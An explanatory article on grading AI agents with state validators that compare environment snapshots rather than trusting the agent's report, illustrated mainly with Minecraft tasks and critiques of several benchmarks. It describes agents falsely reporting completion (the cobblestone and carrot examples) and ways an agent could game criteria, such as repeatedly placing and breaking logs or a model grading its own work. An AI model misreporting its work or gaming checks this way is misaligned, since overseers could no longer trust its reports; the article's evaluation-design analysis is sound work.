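# Grading AI agents by the state of their world: validators that read snapshots instead of the agent's report

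## What is a state validator, and what does it replace?

A state validator is a program that reads records of an AI agent's environment to decide whether the agent completed its task. It compares a record from before the agent started with one from after it stopped, then returns a pass or a fail. Researchers use state validators to test agents in video games, customer-service databases, desktop computers, simulated homes, and other environments where software can read what the agent changed.

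Suppose a Minecraft player asks an AI companion for ten pieces of cobblestone. The companion digs up the stone, walks back and writes in the chat, "done, I gave you the cobblestone." But the ten stones are still in its inventory, so a grader who relies on the chat message would record a success when counting the stones would show a failure.

The companion is an *agent*, a language model together with the software that lets it take actions in an environment over many steps. The *state* is everything true of that environment at one moment, such as where each player stands and what each one carries. Nobody can write all of that down, so a grader works from a *snapshot*, a machine-readable record of part of the state. The *delta* is the difference between the snapshots from before and after the run. In this example, the agent has gained ten cobblestones and the player has gained none.

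A *success criterion* turns the request into a condition on snapshots or deltas, for example "the player holds at least ten more cobblestones than before." The *validator* is the procedure that applies this condition and returns the verdict. Papers also call it a checker, verifier or state-based evaluator. For the cobblestone condition, the validator needs the earlier snapshot because the player may have started with some cobblestones, so the final count alone wouldn't show how many were gained.

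The chat message is a *self-report*, the agent's statement that it has or has not finished. The run also leaves a *transcript*, the record of the agent's messages, actions, tool calls and their results. Many teams give that transcript to a *model judge*, a second language model that decides whether the agent succeeded. A common error is the *false success*, in which the agent reports completion but the state shows otherwise, as in the cobblestone case. Validators also make errors. A *false pass* accepts a run that did not complete the task, and a *false fail* rejects one that did. If the agent had knocked down the player's wall to get the stone, that would be a *side effect*, a change to the state that was not part of the task. Some environments also keep an *event log*, a time-ordered record of what happened during the run, which the agent does not write.

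### Transcript and outcome

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers that Anthropic published in January 2026, distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of one attempt, from the outcome, which is "the final state in the environment at the end of the trial." In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the booking system's database.

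The guide has a similar example from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser. The grader looks for the order in the site's back end, because a confirmation page can appear even when no order exists. An agent that accurately reports what it saw on the screen can still be wrong, so the check is needed even when the agent is honest.

Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and humans, and any of them can grade the transcript or the outcome. The choice of grader is therefore separate from the choice of evidence. For example, code can count the tool calls in a transcript without checking the final state, and a model can grade a printout of the final database. A state validator is code that checks the state. If it is more accurate than a model that read only the transcript, the reason may be the better evidence rather than the use of code.

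Anthropic describes grading by code as fast, cheap and reproducible. But code can reject a valid solution that the programmer did not foresee, and it handles nuance poorly. Model judges cope better with open-ended work but cost more, vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. For a support agent that handles a refund, Anthropic's guide combines the two methods. Code checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, while a model with a written rubric assesses whether the agent showed empathy, which the database does not record.

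Validators are also an alternative to an older method, which compares the agent's actions with a recorded demonstration. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *OSWorld* that this method assumes each task has a single solution and penalizes correct alternatives. In Minecraft, for example, an agent could dig the cobblestone out of a hillside or take it from a chest, and the player would have ten stones either way.

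### What a Minecraft bot can see and do

Minecraft suits this kind of grading because the game already stores its world as data. The world is a three-dimensional grid of blocks, each made of one material, such as dirt, stone or wood. Players break blocks and collect them as items in an inventory with a limited number of slots. Stone dug with a pickaxe yields cobblestone. Fixed recipes turn items into other items, such as eight cobblestones into a furnace. A snapshot of the inventory after crafting shows the new furnace and eight fewer cobblestones.

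Ordinary play has no action for handing an item to another player. One player throws it on the ground and another picks it up, so an agent can easily stop before a delivery is complete. Items left on the ground for five minutes disappear. The game also sets no required goals, so whoever gives an agent a task must also decide what counts as finishing it.

The size of the world limits what a snapshot can record. Minecraft divides its map into *chunks*, columns 16 blocks wide and 16 long. According to the players' wiki on Fandom, one chunk of the ordinary overworld contains 98,304 blocks, so an area of 11 by 11 chunks contains almost 12 million block positions. The game loads only some chunks, mostly those around players, and does not process the rest. A validator's author therefore has to choose which part of the world to record, and the evidence they need may be in a chest in an unloaded chunk.

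Most of these language-model agents play through a programming interface, with no screen or mouse. PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer* is a free JavaScript library that lets a program join a Minecraft server as a player. The bot can query the blocks around it, track nearby creatures and players, manage its inventory, craft, dig, build and chat. Voyager, a well-known early language-model agent for Minecraft, runs on Mineflayer. The library's interface includes `bot.inventory` for the items the bot carries, `bot.entity` for its own body and position, `bot.blockAt` for the block at a given point and `bot.toss` for throwing items away.

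A validator can take its snapshots with the same calls that inform the agent. *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this, reading the inventory and position once before the agent acts and once after. This is convenient, but it limits the validator to information available to the bot. A Minecraft server does not send one player the full contents of another's inventory. In the opening example, a validator that works only through the bot can confirm that the ten cobblestones never left the bot's inventory, which is enough to fail the run. If they had left, the validator would need other evidence, perhaps from the server, to establish that the player now had them.

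### Where the idea comes from

Long before language models existed, computer scientists described processes by the conditions that hold before and after them. In 1969 Tony Hoare proposed a logic for proving programs correct, in which each piece of code has a precondition and a postcondition. If the precondition holds when the code starts, and the code finishes, the postcondition must hold. Two years later Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson took a similar approach to robot planning in their program STRIPS. Each STRIPS action has a precondition, a list of facts it makes true, and a list of facts it removes. A goal is a condition that the final state must meet.

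In software testing, a *test oracle* is whatever determines whether a program's result is right or wrong. A state validator is a test oracle for one task. It takes its form from Hoare's postconditions but gives a much weaker guarantee than a proof, because it checks only one run rather than every possible run.

Household-robot benchmarks applied these ideas to agents that follow instructions in ordinary language. For *TEACh*, Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) recorded pairs of people doing chores together in a simulated home. One person knew the task, could look up where objects were and check progress, and guided the other by text chat. Only the second person could handle the objects. For every session, the researchers stored the simulator's initial state, the sequence of actions and the final state. They defined tasks by the properties of objects, so "make coffee" is complete when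 any mug in the home is clean and filled with coffee, regardless of how it was filled.

In one of the tests that Padmakumar and colleagues built from these sessions, a model takes over from the person partway through. They compare the state changes the model causes with those the person caused, and the model succeeds only if every expected change is present. A softer score gives the fraction of expected changes that the model achieved. People also move things that have nothing to do with the task, so the researchers later filtered the data to keep only changes that directly advanced it.

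*BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines each of 100 household activities by a set of possible initial states and a set of acceptable goal states. It uses a logical language inspired by the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation in automated planning. The language uses predicates, which are statements such as "the potato is cooked" or "the plate is on top of the table" that are true or false of particular objects. The simulator tracks temperature, wetness and position, and software translates those quantities into predicates. One short goal condition can then cover endless physical arrangements that a person would consider equally good.

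A goal may also allow alternatives. Srivastava and colleagues expand it into lists of elementary facts, any one of which would satisfy the goal if all its facts were true. Their success score is

Q = the largest value, over all the lists, of (true facts in the list) / (all facts in the list).

Suppose the goal is for four plates to be either all on the shelf or all in the cupboard. If three are on the shelf and one is in the cupboard, the shelf list scores 3/4 and the cupboard list scores 1/4, so Q is the higher score, 0.75. The activity is complete only when Q reaches 1. Q depends only on the current state, whereas the *TEACh* comparison is based on what changed. Later benchmarks have drawn on both approaches.

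### Four benchmarks outside games

Much of the evidence about validators comes from software that people use at work and at home. In *τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to change orders or reservations while following a written policy. A run passes if the final database is identical to the benchmark's single correct result and the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as a sum of money. The grade therefore depends on both the final state and the transcript.

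Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds a telephone company's support desk. It gives tools to the simulated customer as well as the agent, so the agent may have to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode on a mock phone. Success in these telecom tasks depends only on small functions that test the final state, such as whether the phone has service.

AppWorld (Trivedi and colleagues, 2024) simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon, Spotify and Venmo, which the agent operates by writing code. According to *ProST* (2025), a paper on training small models to work in teams, an agent passes one of AppWorld's 750 tasks only if every hand-written assertion about the final database holds. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) notes that these tests also detect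 collateral damage.

OSWorld puts the agent in front of a real desktop computer running inside a virtual machine. Xie and colleagues wrote 369 tasks for Ubuntu, each with its own starting configuration and a script that judges success from particular files, settings and screen elements retrieved after the run. One script reads Chrome's cookies to check whether the agent deleted those from Amazon, and others open the spreadsheet that the agent was supposed to produce. Impossible tasks are an exception, because the agent earns its point by declaring failure, so its own report decides the grade. Xie and colleagues use "snapshot" differently, for a saved copy of the whole machine that restores it to an earlier condition.

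## How does a validator turn two snapshots into a verdict?

A player's request doesn't contain everything a validator needs. "Collect 20 oak logs" specifies an item and a number, but not whose inventory to read, whether logs already in it count, or how long the agent has. These details are the task's *parameters*. The validator's author sets them before the agent starts, because anyone who chooses the criterion after seeing the result can choose one to fit it.

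When a request leaves out a parameter, the author can set a default or have the agent ask. In Mohan Doss and colleagues' Minecraft system, the agent asks the player one question if a required parameter is missing. When asked for 20 oak logs, it plans to search within 100 blocks, asks whether there are oak trees nearby, and narrows the search to 10 blocks after the player answers. The search radius affects only how the agent works, but if a request for a wall leaves out its location, the player's answer changes which results pass.

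### The procedure

Once the parameters are fixed, the whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
task    = fix_parameters(request)
s0      = read_snapshot(task)
run_agent(task, time_limit)
wait_until_settled()
sT      = read_snapshot(task)
delta   = difference(s0, sT)
results = test_each_condition(task, s0, sT, delta)
return all(results), results
```

In symbols, with s0 for the snapshot before the run and sT for the one after it:

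V(s0, sT, task) = 1 if the conditions c1, c2, ..., cn all hold, and 0 otherwise.

Each condition is a yes-or-no test on the two snapshots and the parameters. Some tasks also need conditions on what must stay the same. For anything countable, the delta is a subtraction:

Δ(item) = count(item, sT) − count(item, s0).

An *absolute* criterion uses only the final snapshot, sT, as in "holds at least 20 logs," while a *delta* criterion uses the difference between the two snapshots, as in "gained at least 20 logs."

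The author can use the formula to run a quick check before any agent runs. V(s0, s0, task) is the verdict on an agent that does nothing. If it is 1, either the task was already complete at the start or the criterion is too weak.

The last line of the procedure returns the individual results along with the verdict. For a failed run, the record might list 7 oak logs before, 22 after, a gain of 15, a required gain of 20, and the bot's inventory as the source. Mohan Doss and colleagues' validators likewise return the state changes behind each verdict and a short reason. Such a record lets a person see whether the agent fell short or the author wrote the wrong condition. It should also mark any reading the validator could not obtain. V is 0 in that case because the evidence doesn't show that the condition was met, but the fault may lie in the snapshot rather than the agent.

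Researchers who control the server can give every agent the same starting state. According to the developer Mojang's release notes for *Minecraft Java Edition 1.21.5*, the game's test environments can set the time of day, the weather and the game rules, and the rules return to their defaults after the test. Without such control, one agent may chop wood at noon while another does it at night among monsters.

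Each run also needs a stopping condition. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) introduced MineCollab, a benchmark of cooking, crafting and building tasks for teams of Minecraft agents. Its online guide, *MineCollab & Running tasks*, includes a practice task in which one agent starts with a wooden axe and has 300 seconds to collect four oak logs. The agent leaves the game when it succeeds or time runs out.

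To stop a run at the moment of success, the validator has to check repeatedly during play, which can change the verdict. If the goal is to collect four logs, an agent that collects four and then burns one as fuel passes if the validator checks every second but fails if the validator reads only the final inventory. The task author has to decide whether reaching the goal is enough or the agent must still satisfy it at the end.

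### Counts, positions, blocks and entities

Inventory counts are the simplest evidence, provided the validator totals items by type and ignores their slots. According to the wiki page *Java Edition protocol/Inventory*, a slot number's meaning depends on which window is open, so comparing slot 10 before and after may compare a place in the bag with a place in a chest. The total should include the off hand and any stack the player is dragging between slots. The validator's author also has to specify which types count, because similar items can be separate types. Stripped oak logs are separate from oak logs, and Mohan Doss and colleagues' players asked for both.

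The validator needs to read equipment separately, because a finished call is weak evidence that the action succeeded. Mineflayer's `equip` call finishes when the bot has equipped the item or the attempt has failed. Its `dig` call finishes when the block breaks or something interrupts the digging. After the call returns, the validator should check what the bot is holding, or check the block.

Position is a decimal number on each of three axes, so a validator that demands exact equality would reject almost every arrival. It tests instead whether the agent is within some distance r of the target (a, b, c):

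√((x − a)² + (y − b)² + (z − c)²) ≤ r.

An agent at (102, 64, 201) is about 2.2 blocks from a target at (100, 64, 200), so it passes with a tolerance of 3 and fails with a tolerance of 2. The distance includes height because otherwise an agent in a field 40 blocks above a mine would count as being in the mine. A sensible tolerance depends on the place. Mohan Doss and colleagues store a radius with each named landmark, such as 6 for a weapon store in their example. For "come to me," the target is the player's position in sT, because the player may have moved since making the request.

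To check blocks, the validator reads the type at each coordinate that matters. Mineflayer can also search for blocks of a given type, but by default it searches at most 16 blocks in each direction from the bot and returns one result. A validator that counts the blocks in a wall with these defaults will find one, however long the wall is. Coordinates are also safer than compass directions. Mineflayer's documentation labels the x axis south and the z axis west, while wiki.vg's *Protocol*, a volunteer-written description of the messages between the game's client and server, has x pointing east and z pointing south.

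*Entities* are the things in the world that are not blocks, such as players, animals, monsters, boats, and items lying on the ground. For "put the cow in the pen," the validator can count cows inside the fence before and after. Each entity has a unique identifier, so if the task requires a particular cow, the validator can record its identifier in s0 and look for it in sT. A missing cow is harder to interpret because the bot's client lists only nearby entities, so the cow may be dead or may have wandered out of range.

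### Twenty oak logs

If an agent starts with 7 oak logs, chops 15 more and stops with 22, it passes the absolute criterion because it holds at least 20, but fails the delta criterion because it gained only 15.

Another agent also starts with 7 logs. It chops 20 more and turns one into four planks, perhaps for a crafting table it then decided not to make. It ends with 26 logs and 4 planks, a gain of 19 logs. The table gives the verdict on each run under four wordings, assuming that both agents cut all their new logs from trees.

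| Criterion | 7 logs, then 22 | 7 logs, then 26 and 4 planks |
|---|---|---|
| Holds at least 20 logs | Pass (22) | Pass (26) |
| Gained at least 20 logs | Fail (15) | Fail (19) |
| Gained at least 20 logs, counting four planks as one log | Fail (15) | Pass (20) |
| Broke at least 20 oak-log blocks | Fail (15) | Pass (20) |

Most players would say that the agent with the planks collected 20 logs and the other did not. But the absolute criterion passes both agents, and the delta criterion fails both.

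Counting planks as quarter-logs does separate them, but an agent could then pass with planks from somebody's chest. For the wording about broken blocks, the validator can use the running totals that, according to wiki.vg, the server keeps for each player and sends to the client on request. These cover blocks mined and items crafted, picked up and dropped. The difference between two readings gives the number of oak-log blocks the agent broke during the run. However, an agent can place a log, break it, and repeat until the total has risen by 20. Requiring both 20 broken blocks and a gain worth 20 logs would stop both tricks, but it would also reject an agent that fetched 20 logs from the player's own storage, which the player might have been happy with.

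So the choice depends on what the request was for. A player about to build a cabin wants enough logs on hand. If the agent already has 25, the helpful response is to say so and collect no more, but a delta criterion would fail the agent for that. A delta criterion is right when the player asks for 20 more logs.

Benchmark designers can avoid the conflict by controlling the starting inventory. In the MineCollab practice task, the agent begins with no logs, so "holds four" and "gained four" always agree. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 12 video games, scores its Minecraft tasks by whether the target item is in the inventory, which is sound as long as the agent did not start with one. A suite such as MineDojo needs more care because its harvest tasks vary the target item, starting inventory and world conditions. In a session with a live player, nobody can empty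 the inventory before each request, so the validator needs the earlier snapshot.

### Four cobblestones

In this task the evidence lies in two inventories. The agent starts with 12 cobblestones and the player with 3. Afterwards the agent has 8. The missing four could be in a chest or with someone else, so the criterion needs a condition on the recipient as well:

Δ(agent, cobblestone) = −4 and Δ(player, cobblestone) = +4.

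These conditions require exactly four. An agent that hands over all 12 fails, though it would pass if the criterion were "at least four." Either reading is defensible, and the author has to pick one.

A live player can make both counts misleading. If the agent's four stones stay on the ground while the player digs up four others nearby, the agent has lost four and the player has gained four, so the validator returns a false pass. Conversely, if the player receives the four stones and immediately builds with two of them, the player's gain is only two, and the validator returns a false fail.

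An event log helps with these cases. Mineflayer raises a `playerCollect` event when something picks up an item, and the event identifies the collector and the item that was on the ground. The validator can match the items the agent threw with the ones the player collected. It has to read the size of each stack, since one item on the ground may represent several cobblestones.

Requests with similar wording can need different tests. Mohan Doss and colleagues' list of player requests includes "Give 4 cobblestones to player" and "Drop 5 cobblestones in front of player." The dropping task is complete when five cobblestones lie near the player or the player has picked them up. If an agent drops five cobblestones near the player and nobody collects them, it has completed the dropping task but not the giving task.

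White and colleagues' platform, MINDcraft, has a single command for giving items to a player, which makes the distinction easy to miss. The command covers only the bot's part, which ends with dropping the items, so a validator should not treat its completion as proof of delivery.

When agents work as a team, the validator may also have to check who holds each item. One of White and colleagues' cooking goals asks two agents to make a cooked rabbit and a mushroom stew, and to end with one agent holding all the food. Adding the two inventories together would pass a team in which each agent kept one dish. The validator has to check that a single agent holds both.

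### A wall ten blocks long and two high

A wall of this size fills 20 positions. If the player specifies a corner (x0, y0, z0) and a direction along the x axis, the positions are (x0 + i, y0 + j, z0), where i runs from 0 to 9 and j is 0 or 1. The validator reads all 20 and passes the run if each contains an acceptable block.

The request in Mohan Doss and colleagues' suite specifies only that the wall should stand next to the house. A wall along the z axis would serve just as well as one along the x axis, so the validator tries every allowed placement and keeps the best:

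M = the largest value, over all placements, of (positions filled correctly) / 20.

Srivastava and colleagues took the same approach to household goals with several acceptable outcomes. The approach takes little compute here. In a square of 21 by 21 blocks at one ground level, a ten-block wall can start at 12 points in each of 21 rows. That makes 252 placements along each axis, or 504 in all, which require about 10,000 block lookups.

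The author also decides what counts as the right block. A Minecraft block can have properties beyond its material, such as the direction it faces, and according to wiki.vg, every combination of properties has its own number. A validator that compares those numbers would reject a log lying on its side in a wall of upright logs. It should compare only materials for a plain wall, but direction may matter for a door in a house plan.

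Natural terrain causes a more serious problem. If the house stands against a cliff and stone is an acceptable material, the search may find a ten-by-two rectangle inside the cliff and pass an agent that built nothing. The earlier snapshot is the remedy. With m0 for the number of correct positions before the run and mT for the number after, the credit for one placement is

(mT − m0) / (20 − m0).

If six of the 20 positions already contained stone and the agent filled seven more, the simple fraction is 13/20, or 0.65. But the agent filled only seven of the 14 empty positions, so this formula gives 0.5. The validator excludes placements that were complete at the start. Even so, an agent could earn full credit by finding a stretch of cliff with a single gap and filling it. On rocky ground, it is better to ask the player where the wall should go and test only that placement.

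M can also serve as *partial credit*. A wall with 18 correct blocks scores 0.9, though V is still 0 because the wall is incomplete. MineCollab scores cooking and crafting tasks as 0 or 1, but gives construction tasks a decimal score based on *edit distance*, the amount of change needed to turn the agents' building into the blueprint. In a simple version, each block to add, remove or replace counts as one edit. A wall with one block missing and one of the wrong material needs two edits, or four if there are also two stray blocks in front of the wall. M is 0.9 in both cases because it covers only the wall's 20 positions.

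White and colleagues' agents can query the blueprint while they work and get a list of what is missing and where, such as an oak door at particular coordinates. This helps the agents, but it also shows them part of the test they will be graded on.

Partial credit records progress that a pass-or-fail verdict discards. Mohan Doss and colleagues list this loss as a limitation of their own validators, which return only pass or fail. But a score based on the fraction of blocks in place measures the final building, not the work that went into it. White and colleagues often saw one agent lay a layer of stone and another destroy it, and a final snapshot gives no credit for that layer. Such a score also treats all blocks as equally useful, though a house that is 95 percent complete may lack its door. Some researchers therefore score meaningful steps. In the puzzle game Baba Is You, Park and colleagues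 give partial credit for sub-goals such as breaking the rule that makes walls impassable.

### The bot's copy and the server's record

A Minecraft server holds the official world, and each player's client keeps a copy of the nearby part, which it updates from the server's messages. A Mineflayer bot is a client, so a validator that gets the inventory or a block through the bot reads the bot's copy, which can differ from the server's record.

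One cause is the delay between the client displaying a placed block and the server confirming it. If the server rejects the block, perhaps because another player is standing there, the client removes it when the reply arrives. A snapshot from before the reply could include a wall block that was never in the official world, which players call a *ghost block*. Mineflayer's `placeBlock` call finishes only when the server has confirmed the block, so an agent that waits for each call to finish mostly avoids the problem.

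Inventories can lag too. *Inventory can rubberband due to server sending late packet responses*, a bug report that Mojang classes as plausible, describes items on a slow connection jumping back to their old slots before settling in the new ones. Counting items by type mostly avoids this problem because the total stays the same.

Waiting does not always correct the client's copy. Pulkkinen reported a bug, since confirmed by Mojang, in *Closing a container concurrently with server-side inventory changes desyncs client*. When a player closes a chest, the client drops the chest window before the server receives the close message. If the player picks up an item in that interval, the server addresses the update to the chest window, and the client discards it. The pickup animation plays, but the item never appears in the client's inventory. Pulkkinen demonstrated this with a simulated delay of one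 second. A validator reading such a client would count 19 logs when the server has 20, and would fail a successful run. The report concerns the official client, however, and Mineflayer is separate software that may handle the message differently.

Distance is another cause, because the server reports block changes only within the client's render distance. Mineflayer returns `null` for a block in a chunk that the client has not loaded. Air is its own block type, so `null` means the block is unknown, not empty. A validator for "clear the trees from this field" that treats `null` as "no log here" would pass an agent that walked away from the field without clearing it. Similarly, if the recipient of the cobblestones is too far away, the bot has no position for that player.

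Chests pose a similar problem, because the client can detect a chest but the server sends its contents only when the player opens it. Mohan Doss and colleagues' snapshots therefore list where chests are but not what they contain. To check a request such as putting wood into the chest in front of the player, the bot has to open the chest both before and after the run. An older reading is unreliable because someone else may have used the chest since.

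All these gaps have workarounds on the client side. The bot can walk back to the building site and use Mineflayer's `waitForChunksToLoad` before it reads the blocks. If the agent's position is part of the criterion, the validator has to record it before it moves the bot. A second client stationed at the site can read the blocks instead, so the agent can stay where it stopped.

Reading from the server is more direct. An operator can use the game's `/data get` command to print a player's stored inventory or the contents of a chest that nobody has opened. Software running inside the server can read both inventories and all the blocks at a single moment between two *ticks* (the steps in which the game advances, 20 per second). This avoids counting items twice. If a validator counts the agent's cobblestones just before the throw and the player's just after the pickup, four stones appear in both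 counts. However, the server does not keep every chunk in memory, and the saved files on disk, which a program can also read, may be older than the live world.

There is still an argument for limiting the validator to what the bot can see, because its findings could pass hidden information to the agent. Mohan Doss and colleagues forbid their agent to use operator commands or to scan beyond loaded chunks, so that no model gains from hidden information, and they judge from the same limited evidence. The validator's findings also go back into the run as suggestions for repairing a failed step. If the validator could read the contents of closed chests, its suggestions might tell the agent where the pickaxe was. A benchmark can avoid this problem by withholding the final verdict from the agent until the run is over. It can then compute that verdict from the server's record while still limiting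 the agent to what the client allows. For a delivery to another player, the server's record is usually the only way to read the recipient's inventory.

### When to read

The validator should take the first snapshot after setup and before the agent's first action. MineCollab's software adds the agents to the world, then grants permissions and hands out starting items, and its guide allows about five minutes for everything to load. If the validator takes s0 before the items arrive, it counts them as gains. The agent with 7 logs at the start and 22 at the end would show a gain of 22 and pass "gained at least 20," even though it chopped only 15.

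The second snapshot has to wait until the world stops changing. Messages from the server may still be on their way, and a thrown item can't be picked up for about two seconds, during which the cobblestones are in neither inventory. Mineflayer's `waitForTicks` can add a fixed pause, such as 60 ticks (three seconds). A more careful validator reads the relevant values repeatedly until two or three consecutive readings agree, with an upper limit in case they never do.

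A longer wait is not always better, because the player may spend the stones in the meantime, or a creeper (a monster that explodes) may blow a hole in the wall.

Some processes take longer than any reasonable pause. A furnace needs ten seconds (200 ticks) per item. An agent asked for three blocks of glass might load three pieces of sand, announce that it has finished, and stop. After three seconds the furnace has produced nothing, and after 30 seconds all three blocks are ready but still inside it. If the player asked to have the glass in hand, the agent stopped too early and should fail at either time. If the player asked only for the glass to be made, the verdict depends on the length of the pause, so the author should fix that length along with the other parameters.

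## How have Minecraft studies graded their agents?

Minecraft researchers have used programs, language models and human judges to grade agents, and they don't always make clear which. One unclear case is MineNPC-Task, the Microsoft study whose players asked for the oak logs, cobblestones and wall in the previous section. It has snapshots, deltas and written success criteria, but a language model probably makes the final decision.

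### Forty-four requests from eight players

Mohan Doss and colleagues published the study in January 2026. They collected requests during live play to test agents on things that players really ask for. Eight experienced players took part. In each session, the researchers explained the interface, led the player through demonstrations of remembering a named place, fetching an item and gathering resources, and then let the player choose a task. The demonstrations may have influenced what the players asked for.

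The suite contains 44 requests: 12 on mining and gathering, 8 on tools, 8 on farming, 7 on building, 3 on crafting and 6 on storage. They range from "Harvest 5 wheat" to building a sand pyramid with a five-by-five base. Some are nearly the same, such as the six tool requests that ask the agent to fetch a pickaxe from storage.

The agent runs on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and splits each request into a plan, usually of three to five subtasks. For "get me a pick_axe," the plan is to go to the weapon store, select a pickaxe and return. Each subtask has a name, a list of the subtasks that must come first, its parameters, a clarifying question and a success criterion. The model then writes JavaScript for Mineflayer, and a reviewing step checks the code before it runs. Afterward, an evaluator judges whether the subtask succeeded. If it did, the next one begins; otherwise the agent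 suggests a repair, and the player decides whether to retry, go back a step or pause.

The ban on operator commands and hidden information extends to the world's *seed*, the number the game uses to generate terrain. A program that knew the seed could work out where the diamonds are. Mohan Doss and colleagues discard any run that breaks these rules. They had good reason to be strict. In 2023, *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues) noted that many researchers claimed their techniques had solved a well-known Minecraft test, obtaining a diamond, but they had often given the agent the full game state or simplified the game.

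### What the snapshot leaves out

Mohan Doss and colleagues' snapshot records the bot's position, health, hunger, equipment, inventory, potion effects and current movement. It also records the time, the weather, nearby creatures and players, recently seen chests, the block the bot is working on, recent chat, and the types of surrounding blocks.

The snapshot is enough to grade "Harvest 5 wheat," but not the wall, because it lists the names of surrounding blocks without their coordinates. Twenty planks could produce the same list whether they were stacked in a wall or scattered on the ground. The snapshot also doesn't include the inventory of a player who receives a delivery.

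Images from the bot's camera may fill some of the gaps. Mohan Doss and colleagues include such an image in their diagram of the evaluator but omit it from their written lists of evidence. A person or a model that accepts images could often recognize a wall in it, but a few lines of code that compare inventories could not use it.

### Who decides?

Mohan Doss and colleagues call their validators simple and machine-checkable, which suggests a coded test for each subtask, but their appendix suggests that a language model judges the bot instead. It contains a system prompt (a model's standing instructions) addressed to a "Validation AI Agent" that evaluates the bot by analyzing the state of the world.

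The validator's output record looks more like a model's than a program's. It has fields for the verdict and the state changes, as well as relevant chat messages, suggestions, a question for the player, a summary of the validator's reasoning, and a confidence score from 0 to 10. A program would not need a confidence score to subtract 7 logs from 22. The planning model also writes the success criterion in ordinary text when the request arrives. According to the appendix, the validation module interprets results in light of the player's past behavior.

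Mohan Doss and colleagues announce the release of their validators, and the harness may contain coded tests, but the paper includes none. Most likely, code takes the snapshots and a model, presumably GPT-4o, reads them and grades the agent. The evaluator would then be a model judge with good evidence rather than a state validator.

The difference matters because the same model would then interpret the request, write the criterion and the code, and grade the result. One player asked for wood-related blocks to be put in a chest. If the model takes this to mean logs, it will write a criterion about logs, put only logs in the chest and pass itself, leaving the player's planks and stairs where they were. A person writing the test separately might catch the mistake.

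It also makes models hard to compare. Suppose two agents collect wheat, bake bread and then fail to deliver it. If the first split the request into four subtasks and the second into eight, their failure rates are 25 percent and 12.5 percent for the same result. Mohan Doss and colleagues want other researchers to swap in different models and get comparable numbers, which would require the same subtasks and criteria for every model. The published list of 216 subtasks is a start, though it repeats some entries and leaves out the criteria.

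Chat is another weak point because the agent posts progress messages there, so its own claims can become evidence for the verdict. White and colleagues published a MineCollab transcript in which one agent thanks another for a carrot and lists it among its possessions, but the inventory reading that follows shows only planks and string. A judge that trusted the chat would have counted the carrot as delivered.

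Mohan Doss and colleagues do not report comparing the evaluator's verdicts with human ones. A player was present at every run, and the researchers recorded the screen and sound, so they could have asked each player whether the subtask was complete or had someone grade the recordings afterwards.

### Seventy-one failures

GPT-4o failed 71 of the 216 subtasks (33 percent). The model was already old when the study appeared, so this failure rate is a poor guide to what current agents can do. The rate also includes any mistakes the evaluator made. Mohan Doss and colleagues sort the failures as follows.

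| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code and execution | 24 | A resource count that is not a number |
| Inventory and tools | 10 | Harvesting with a pickaxe |
| Misunderstood context | 7 | A request with an unclear meaning |
| Reference | 6 | "The block I'm looking at" |
| Navigation | 5 | A destination that moves |

These add up to 52, which leaves 19 failures, more than a quarter of the total, without a category. Mohan Doss and colleagues introduce the list as recurring patterns, so they may have left out the unusual cases. But if all 19 were navigation failures, navigation would tie with code as the most common category.

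Another apparent error is the average of 4.9 tasks per user that Mohan Doss and colleagues give, since 44 tasks divided among eight players is 5.5. Their appendix correctly gives 4.9 as the average number of subtasks per task (216/44), so that figure was probably used here by mistake.

More seriously, Mohan Doss and colleagues don't report how many complete requests succeeded. They write only that most players reached their goals after one or more attempts. One failed step can spoil a whole request. If each subtask had an independent 67 percent chance of success, a five-step plan would finish without a failure about 14 percent of the time (0.67⁵). Failures in real play are not independent, and players could help the agent recover, so the true figure could be quite different.

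Five of the eight players completed a previously failed task by simplifying the goal, clarifying a parameter or guiding the bot themselves. These recoveries are useful for studying how people and agents work together, but they are harder to interpret as a measure of the agent because some of them changed the task. A player who accepts a smaller house, for example, also makes the success criterion easier to meet.

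### Tests written as code

Minecraft studies used coded tests before they used language-model agents. In the 2022 suite MineDojo, code could check the simulator's state for "programmatic" tasks, such as harvesting an item. The suite's other 1,560 tasks, called "creative", had only a written description.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) object in *MCU* that only the programmatic tasks had a clear success signal and could run as a benchmark. The list of creative tasks was also uneven. It included a nether portal (a gateway to another dimension) more than once, and one entry was to design and build a transportation system for the agent's city. To grade that task, someone has to decide what counts as a finished transportation system.

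White and colleagues avoided this problem in MineCollab by choosing tasks with a definite product. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.64 in cooking, 0.47 in crafting and 0.36 in construction. The first two scores are shares of tasks completed. The third is the average closeness to the blueprint, so the agents might not have finished any buildings.

White and colleagues also used these scores to choose training data for a small Llama model. They ran a larger Llama model on practice tasks and kept the successful runs, 103 of 635 in cooking and 158 of 1,645 in crafting. For construction they kept the top quarter by score, whether or not the building was complete. After they trained the small model to imitate those runs, its score rose from 0.01 to 0.18 in cooking, from 0 to 0.28 in crafting and from 0 to 0.20 in construction. When researchers use a validator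 this way, a false pass inflates a score and also adds a faulty run to the next model's training data.

Writing a test for every task takes time, so *MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used language models to do it. A team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 selected linked steps, built a Minecraft scene for them and wrote a coded check, called a *milestone*, for each step. The player agent sees only the final goal and has to work out the earlier steps. It gets 1,800 turns of a tenth of a second each, three minutes in total, and the program checks the milestones after every turn.

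The agents that write milestones can't invent new kinds of test. They fill in templates:

- The agent holds at least a given number of an item.
- The agent is near a target and facing it.
- The agent is inside a given box.
- A box contains at least, or at most, a given number of blocks or creatures.

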